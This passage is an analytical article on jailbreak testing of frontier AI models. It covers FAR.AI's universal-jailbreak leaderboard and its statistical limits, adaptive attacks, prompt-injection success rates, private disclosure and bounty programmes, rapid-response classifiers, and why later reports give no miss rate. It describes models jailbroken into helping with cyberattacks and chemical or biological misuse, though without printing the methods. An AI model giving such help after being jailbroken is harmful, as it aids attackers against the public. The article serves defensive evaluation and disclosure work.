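Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than Grok and Gemini, and the difference is too large for grading errors to explain. The automated grader missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in a check against human labels, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. A jailbreak that worked on nearly every request would still usually have got through the first stage.

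But many jailbreaks could exist despite the clean results. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.3%. The toolkit can make more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 without making this result surprising. FAR.AI warns that finding no universal jailbreak in its tests doesn't certify a model as secure.

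FAR.AI also tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier. The leaderboard therefore doesn't show how the version launched in June would have done.

The biggest omission is adaptive attacks, such as UK AISI's automated Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Timm and colleagues describe these attacks as particularly effective against the most robust models but substantially more expensive, and left them for later because running them on every combination would have cost too much. UK AISI's human testers had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its launch, often within hours. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A model can therefore pass FAR.AI's test and still be vulnerable to skilled attackers.

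Passing a simpler test is even weaker evidence that a model will resist jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test*, another FAR.AI study, examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The model refused every harmful request that the testers made directly, but three kinds of attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. The jailbroken model remained nearly as good at biology, chemistry and coding as before.

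The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers more recent models and combines 17 benchmarks. Most of the figures iAfrica gives, based on reporting by TechCrunch, are about problems other than jailbreaks. In the prompt-injection tests, for example, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

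The main finding on jailbreaks is that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. This fits earlier evidence on repeated attempts and long conversations. Without rates for each model, however, it doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra resists such pressure better than its predecessor.

FAR.AI argues that uneven safeguards make everyone less safe, because an attacker who fails to jailbreak one model can move to another. This is probably true for abilities that many models share, but less so for abilities that only the best-guarded models have, because attackers who want those still have to get past the stronger safeguards.

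### Reporting a jailbreak

With ordinary software, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately, waits for a fix and then publishes. Many companies encourage this by paying outsiders bounties for valid reports. Researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review through a programme Anthropic has opened on HackerOne, a platform that many companies use for bounties. Anthropic is also creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

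Jailbreaks are harder to report privately than ordinary software flaws. Usually only one company has to fix a software flaw, but a persuasive framing or a disguise may work on several companies' models. If a researcher tells only one of them, the others stay exposed. FAR.AI sent the leading developers an unredacted version of its report before publication. The public version omits details of the successful attacks, and FAR.AI offers the full version to governments, developers and established security researchers on request.

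Redacting a jailbreak makes it harder to copy but also harder to verify, because outsiders need to see the method to confirm that it works. Public announcements, like the one a hacker made soon after Fable 5's launch, are therefore best treated as unconfirmed claims until someone with access to the method has reproduced the jailbreak and established what help the model gave.

Anthropic's severity scale gives researchers a reason to report jailbreaks privately. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if only a trusted reporter knows about it and gets the full score if it is posted online, so a low severity rating can rise quickly after a leak.

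After Amazon's report, the government became involved before everyone agreed on the facts. Anthropic says it received the order without any details of the concern, and it spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let it test the safeguards built in response. These steps might have shortened the dispute over Fable 5, although the two sides could still have disagreed about how serious the technique was.

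An AI Frontiers article co-written by one of the leaderboard's researchers argues that jailbreaks become more dangerous with each new release because models keep getting better at offensive hacking. It says Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. Criminals don't submit their methods to bounty programmes, so developers have to find those jailbreaks in their own records.

### Fixing it quickly

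A developer that can't block every jailbreak before release can try to shorten the time each one works. In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed an approach called rapid response. The developer watches for new jailbreaks and uses a language model to generate many variations of each one it finds. It then trains a classifier on the variations to block similar attacks as well as the original.

Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 also aimed to block a newly discovered technique with a classifier. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show whether similar attacks still work. The same is true of OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5.6.

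Fable 5 was also offline while Anthropic worked on the fix, whereas a developer normally has to respond while people are still using the model. If people successfully used a leaked jailbreak 500 times a day, they would use it 1,000 times before a fix that took two days, and 9,000 times before one that took 18 days, the time between the order and the lifting of the controls. Any fix made after the first use may be too late if the jailbreak unlocks something catastrophic.

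Each fix can also add false alarms, as the new classifier did for people writing ordinary code. The severity scales could help, since a developer might reasonably leave a CJS-0 jailbreak unfixed.

Rapid response depends on the developer controlling the model. DeepSeek can release a safer version of its model but can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

### Why later discoveries don't give a miss rate

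The number of jailbreaks reported after release may be a poor measure of how well testers did. If testers find 40 serious jailbreaks before launch and outsiders report ten more afterwards, the testers appear to have missed 10 out of 50, or 20%, but that figure leaves out any jailbreaks that nobody has reported.

But if six of the ten later jailbreaks reach only a safety margin, and the testers were looking for serious ones, the miss rate is 4 out of 44, or about 9%. If all ten are serious and criminals are secretly using another 30, the miss rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%. The outsiders' reports are the same in all three cases, and none of the calculations includes jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

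The number of reports also depends on how hard people look. A popular model attracts more attackers than an obscure one, and a bounty programme can increase the number of reports even if the model hasn't changed. Ten reports after a million hours of attempts would be a much better result than ten after 1,000 hours, but developers can't easily tell how many hours outsiders have spent.

OpenAI hasn't said how many jailbreaks its outside testers found in GPT-5.6 before launch, so even the simplest calculation is impossible for that model. Products also change after release. Anthropic, for example, updates its classifiers as it learns about new techniques, and an update that reduces false alarms could let through jailbreaks that the tested version blocked.

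To find out why a jailbreak got past testing, a developer can keep the exact version that its testers attacked, including the classifiers, and try each confirmed jailbreak on it. If the jailbreak works on that version, the testers missed it. If it fails repeatedly there but works on the current product, a later change probably created the weakness.
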